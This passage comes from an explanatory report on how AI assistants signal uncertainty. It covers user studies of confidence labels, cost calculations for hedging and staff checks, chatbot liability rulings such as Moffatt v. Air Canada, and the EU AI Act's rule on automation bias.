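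The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show whether labels are better than no labels. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles. A real system's labels would usually fall between the two extremes tested.

Participants rated the advice almost as useful with miscalibrated labels as with calibrated ones (2.09 and 2.21 on a four-point scale), so their ratings would not have revealed the bad labels. Ratings differed much more between high-confidence and low-confidence labels (2.48 and 1.87). A company that chose a design by user ratings alone might therefore choose the label that sounds most confident.

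Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that people sometimes made better decisions when an AI system appeared more confident than it was. Exaggerated confidence could help if people give good advice too little weight, but it would also make wrong advice more persuasive.

Labels had much weaker effects in *When Should I Trust This?*, which included an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots showed the system's confidence as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer with icons for sources. Others showed only the source icons or nothing extra.

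On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no clear difference to their trust. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points if the answer was wrong, and people were especially harsh on wrong answers marked as high confidence.

Participants rated the chatbot but did not have to decide whether to use its answer, so these results don't show how many errors the indicators would prevent. They could also read the complete answer, which may have mattered more to them than the label. In the test of opening phrases, people had little besides the AI's wording to base their decisions on.

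Some users may also misunderstand confidence percentages. In interviews with eight people for the same research, some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from a source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. An 85% label would give her a reason to check less, even though a calibrated system gets 15% of such answers wrong.

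### Highlighting doubtful words and claims

A single label can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty, in an experiment with 192 Americans who had a degree but no medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four of them. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

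One group saw a red bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. A third saw red shading on individual words, darker for words the model had given a lower probability. The last group saw no indication of uncertainty.

| How the answer showed uncertainty | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
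|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram of claims | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. When words were shaded, people agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. They may have taken unshaded words as confirmed. But a word can have a low probability just because another word would fit equally well, and a model can give a high probability to an invented fact.

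People who saw the diagram checked the model's answers less. They clicked links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They seem to have skipped mostly unnecessary searches, since they searched for 34% of the questions when the model was wrong and 16% when it was right. But their accuracy did not improve, and the diagram left them less confident in their own answers.

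Other studies of highlighting had different results. *When Should I Trust This?* describes one in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more right answers. In another, programmers finished tasks faster when an AI tool highlighted the code they would probably have to edit. It is easier for a programmer to test a change, often by running the code, than for a patient to test a drug dose.

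### A general notice

Many chatbots display the same notice with every answer, such as a reminder that they can make mistakes. In an online experiment in Germany in 2023, 508 people imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation with a fictional chatbot. Half also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. People's existing attitudes towards chatbots were far more closely related to both.

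Many participants may not have taken in the notice, since 55% failed a question about what the study had told them about the chatbot's sources. But the results were much the same among those who passed. The experiment also can't show whether the notice would have protected anyone from an error, because the chatbot's information was correct and trusting it less would have been harmful.

A notice that is the same on every answer can't show users which answers to check. It might still help someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent things, such as the lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine.

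### Why the results conflict

The studies' results differ partly because some signals identified errors much better than others. Fregosi's team and Poelitz's team knew which answers were wrong, so they could put warnings on those. Villavicencio's team used the uncertainty a real model produced, and such models are often confident even when they are wrong.

A simple calculation shows how well a warning has to separate wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a share e of an assistant's answers are wrong, and warnings appear on a share t of the wrong answers and u of the right ones. Rejecting a wrong answer saves the user L, and rejecting a right one costs her B. If a warning makes her equally likely to reject either kind, warnings help on average when

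$$\frac{t}{u}>\frac{1-e}{e}\times\frac{B}{L}$$

If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time needs warnings that are more than nine times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. The threshold rises because a more accurate assistant gives more right answers that a warning could lead users to reject.

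The calculation changes if the user can check an answer instead of rejecting it. Take the traveller who can ask a shopkeeper, which takes 4 minutes, before risking a wrong turn that costs 20. Checking a wrong answer saves her 16 minutes and checking a right one costs her 4:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Required ratio if the user rejects the answer | Required ratio if she can check it |
|---|---|---|
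| 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 1% | 99 | 24.75 |

The same hedge can help someone with a reliable source nearby and harm someone who can only guess. For the hedge to help, checking must also be likely to give the right answer. One of Villavicencio's participants reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

Users also do better if they know something the model doesn't. In the puzzle, people knew which piece they had meant, so a description was often enough to reveal a mistake. People didn't have this advantage in an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), which Poelitz and colleagues summarise in their review. Participants accepted an AI system's advice more often when its confidence score was high, but their decisions did not improve, because the cases with low scores, where they relied more on their own judgment, were also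 hard for them.

Hedging every answer removes the need to choose which ones to hedge, but it makes the ratio exactly 1. Checking every set of directions is worth the traveller's time only if more than 20% of them are wrong. If 10% are wrong, checking 100 sets takes 400 minutes and saves 200.

If an AI assistant hedges every answer, a user will probably soon stop checking. Constant hedging carries no more information than a uniformly confident tone, and users who learn to ignore it may also ignore the few hedges that matter. Users who take every hedge seriously will reject or recheck answers that were right. If the assistant says "I'm not sure" about both a pasta recipe and whether two medicines are safe together, the user still doesn't know whether to call a pharmacist.

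## What organisations should decide before deploying an assistant

A town council that puts an assistant on its website can limit which questions the assistant answers, send some to staff, look up the correct answers and watch how people respond to wrong ones. The residents who use the assistant can't do these things. The council usually can't retrain the model, which comes from an outside developer, so these measures are its main protection against confident errors.

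### Which questions the assistant should answer

Some wrong answers cost residents far more than others. Someone who gets the wrong opening hours for the swimming pool wastes a bus fare, but someone who gets the wrong deadline for a benefit claim may lose hundreds of pounds. Suppose the assistant has a chance p of being right, a wrong answer costs L, and having a member of staff answer instead costs H. If staff are always right, the council should pass the question to them when

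$$(1-p)\,L>H$$

In an example with invented costs, having staff answer a question costs £5, a wasted trip costs £10 and a missed deadline costs £500. The assistant should then answer the pool question if it is at least 50% likely to be right, but the benefit question only if it is at least 99% likely. As with the earlier rule for answering or abstaining, the threshold rises with the harm an error would do. But staff make mistakes too. If they get 2% of deadlines wrong and the assistant gets 1% wrong, passing these questions to staff costs more and causes more errors than letting the assistant answer.

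At night there may be nobody to take over, so the assistant can only answer or abstain. H is then the harm caused by waiting until morning. Waiting does almost no harm if the deadline is next month, but a resident whose deadline is midnight needs the best available answer, with a clear warning.

The council also has to estimate p for each kind of question. Staff have to check a sample of answers, because the council can't simply rely on a model's reported confidence of 99%. If they check 300 answers and find no errors, that is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, since an assistant that was wrong 1% of the time would get 300 in a row right only about 5% of the time.

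Few organisations can check 300 answers on every topic. For questions about their own rules and prices, it is less work to have staff write each answer once and have the assistant display that text instead of composing its own. The assistant may still pick the wrong passage, but it can't make up a deadline.

### How to express doubt, and when to leave it out

A hedge is useful when it specifies what is doubtful and how the user can check it. For example, the assistant could write, "The deadline is probably 31 March, but it may differ for people who moved here this year. The benefits office can confirm it." The user can act on this, but not on a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

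An assistant's usual wording comes from its developer. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It treats calibration as part of honesty, so Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". It also opposes "hedge-everything" help, counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest if their purpose is to avoid controversy or placate people, and says that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe.

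OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, gives a more practical reason for expressing doubt. The October 2025 version lists it as one way to reduce the impact of errors, along with avoiding mistakes and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

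Anthropic's rule covers too little confidence as well as too much, while OpenAI's aim of reducing the impact of errors is mainly a reason to add doubt. Neither rule specifies how closely a model's confidence must match its accuracy. Both companies also accept that their models may fall short. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target. A council can therefore learn from these documents what the developers are aiming for, but not how often a particular model will sound sure about a wrong deadline.

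There is a good case for hedging much less than a cautious organisation might want, because assistants now answer many ordinary questions so reliably that constant hedging may waste more of users' time than it saves. Suppose an assistant gets 990 of 1,000 answers right but hedges all 1,000, and each hedge leads a user to spend four minutes checking. Users then spend 4,000 minutes to catch 10 errors, which is worthwhile only if the average error would have lost them more than 400 minutes.

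But an assistant that is 99% accurate on average can be much less reliable on some questions. Suppose 950 of the questions are common and the assistant gets about one of them wrong, while the other 50 are obscure and it gets nine wrong. If it hedges only on the obscure questions, users spend 200 minutes checking and catch nine errors. That is worthwhile if catching an average error saves more than about 22 minutes. The argument against hedging is therefore strong when the assistant hedges constantly, but much weaker when it hedges only a few doubtful answers.

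Leaving out hedges makes most sense for tasks where users will notice a mistake quickly or can easily undo it, such as drafting a letter, suggesting names for a festival or writing code that a programmer will test at once. It also makes sense for widely documented facts on which staff have measured a very low error rate. It is a bad idea for drug doses, legal deadlines and facts that few sources mention, because an error may do serious harm before anyone discovers it.

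### What staff should check

Staff can also correct answers before residents see them. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 answers a week, of which 100 are wrong, and staff have time to check 100. If every answer sounds equally confident, staff can only choose answers at random, and they will find about 10 errors. If the assistant flags 100 answers as doubtful and 60 of these are wrong, staff can find 60 errors in the same time by checking the flagged answers.

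| | Random checks | Checks of flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 100 | 100 |
| Errors found | 10 | 60 |
| Errors left | 90 | 40 |
| Share of unchecked answers that are wrong | 10% | 4.4% |

The 40 remaining errors are among the 900 unflagged answers. Residents who know about the flags may assume that these answers are safe and follow more of the wrong ones. The flags would do more harm than good only if the share of wrong answers that residents follow rose by a factor of more than 2.25 (90/40).

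Only careful users could relax that much, as when an assistant becomes more accurate. If residents follow 30% of wrong answers when staff check at random, they act on 27 errors. If the flags relaxed them enough to follow 80%, they would act on 32. Such a large change seems unlikely, since missing hedges had little or no effect of this kind in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, although people might relax more over months of use.

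The council can avoid the problem by showing the flags only to staff. But staff may also come to assume that unflagged answers are right, so they should keep checking a few of them at random. If they check 90 flagged answers and 10 unflagged ones each week, they will find about 54 errors, instead of the 60 they would find in 100 flagged answers, but they will also learn how often the flags miss an error. This will take time, because a week's sample of ten unflagged answers will usually contain no errors. After ten weeks, staff can expect to have found about four errors in 100 unflagged answers. If they have found ten, the flags have probably become less useful.

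Flags show which answers are most likely to be wrong, but not which errors would do the most harm. If error rates are the same for every topic, the earlier costs imply that checking a flagged answer about the pool prevents an average loss of £6 (60% of £10), compared with £22 (4.4% of £500) for an unflagged answer about a benefit deadline. Staff should check the benefit answers first, even if the assistant sounds sure of them.

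### Testing the assistant with users

Developers' accuracy tests show how often a model is right, but not which errors people will notice. Two versions of an assistant can give the same answers with different wording, score the same on accuracy, and lead users to very different decisions. The council can find this out with a test before launch:

1. Collect questions that residents really ask, along with the assistant's answers, and have staff mark each answer right or wrong.
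2. Choose about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that there are enough errors to study. Use errors the assistant really made, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot.
3. Assign participants at random to different versions of the assistant. Have another group answer the questions without it.
4. Ask participants what they would do, and let them look things up or call the office as they could at home.
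5. Count how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, and keep the two figures separate.

Suppose the test compares a firmly worded version with one that hedges doubtful answers. In the invented results below, a good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one:

| | Firm version | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 80% |
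| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 40% |
| Good decisions in the test, where half the answers are wrong | 60% | 70% |
| Good decisions in real use, where a tenth are wrong | 84% | 78% |

The hedged version does better in the test but worse in real use, so a single test score would have misled the council. With separate figures, the council can recalculate the result for any error rate.

The council can also consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. Out of 1,000 real answers, users of the firm version reject 90 right answers and accept 70 wrong ones, while users of the hedged version reject 180 right answers and accept 40 wrong ones. With the hedged version, users accept 30 fewer wrong answers but reject 90 more right ones. It is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably true of benefit deadlines but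 not of pool hours, so the council might use different wording for each.

The group without the assistant shows whether residents need it. If they usually find the right deadline on the council's website, an assistant that sometimes gives them a wrong one could leave them worse off, even if most of its answers are right. The council should also include residents who use other languages, because hedges that make English speakers careful may have less effect on them.

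A test result can become out of date when the developer changes the model. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at two settings because users preferred faster replies. It also lowered a third setting by mistake, which it restored in February. In March, it withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT and continued existing conversations with newer models. An organisation whose staff use such a product should repeat at least a small part of the test after each major change.

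### Who pays for a wrong answer

Companies have a commercial reason to make their assistants sound sure, because users can judge an answer's tone immediately but often can't judge its accuracy. OpenAI said its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant made answers more accurate and reduced unnecessary caveats. The update also reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so it didn't simply make the assistant sound more confident. OpenAI said the changes reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Such feedback can show that a caveat annoyed users, but it rarely shows that the caveat would have prevented an error they never noticed.

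A company may also pay little for the errors its assistant makes. Suppose a wrong answer costs a customer $650, and one in 50 affected customers notices, complains and wins the money back. The company then pays an average of $13 per error. If preventing each error would cost $20, the company saves money by leaving the assistant as it is.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, shows how much effort a customer may need to recover such a loss. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt bought two tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied in time. But according to another page on the website,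 the airline did not give the discount after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

Moffatt claimed a refund for negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points. It understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this because a chatbot is just part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page, which the chatbot's answer had linked to. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part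 of its website against another.

Fifteen months after the flights, Air Canada had to pay Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so the chatbot's wrong answer had brought the airline a sale. A company can profit from such an error if most misled customers give up.

The decision is a limited guide to other cases. Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on or explain how its chatbot worked, so a company that provided both might do better. In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, but expected many similar cases.

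German courts have since reached similar conclusions. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, issued on 12 May 2026 and not yet final in early June. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had told people that the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. A consumer organisation sued under the law against misleading commercial practices, and the court ordered the clinic to stop the false claims. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the court held the doctors responsible regardless of what data the chatbot had learned from, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

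In another German case, over defamatory statements in the AI summaries above Google's search results, the company argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information and can check it themselves. The court rejected this defence and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities, according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Mugglehead's *German court rules Google liable for AI-generated false statements* reports that the ruling, by the Munich Regional Court, is preliminary. But it suggests that a general warning, which does little to protect users, does little to protect a company from liability either.

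Claims for defamation may be harder to win in the United States. Courts there traditionally ask whether the defendant knew a statement was false, or was reckless or negligent, and a model has no such state of mind. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead ask whether the company designed or deployed the model recklessly, or failed to correct false statements after learning of them. Claimants may also need technical information, held by the company, about how the model produced a statement. Even so, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, one company is seeking more than $100 million from Google because customers cancelled contracts after an AI tool made an allegedly false statement about it. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to a state court in Minnesota.

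Air Canada lost over its own refund rule and the clinic over its doctors' qualifications, facts that both could easily have looked up. Approved texts would probably have prevented both errors. An organisation that records wrong answers and corrects them promptly will also find it easier to show that it took reasonable care.

### The EU's rule on over-reliance

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming over-reliance as a risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

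These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. High-risk systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't.

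A council assistant that gives opening hours would not normally count as high-risk, but one that helps officials decide who qualifies for a benefit probably would. Whatever the risk, all organisations that use AI systems in their work must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Before the 2026 regulation softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

Knowing about over-reliance may not do much to prevent it. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the problem. A council official with three minutes per case may know all about automation bias and still accept the system's recommendation because she has no time to check it. Before relying on her oversight, the council could run a trial that includes some cases with known errors, give her the usual three minutes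 for each case, and count how many errors she catches.
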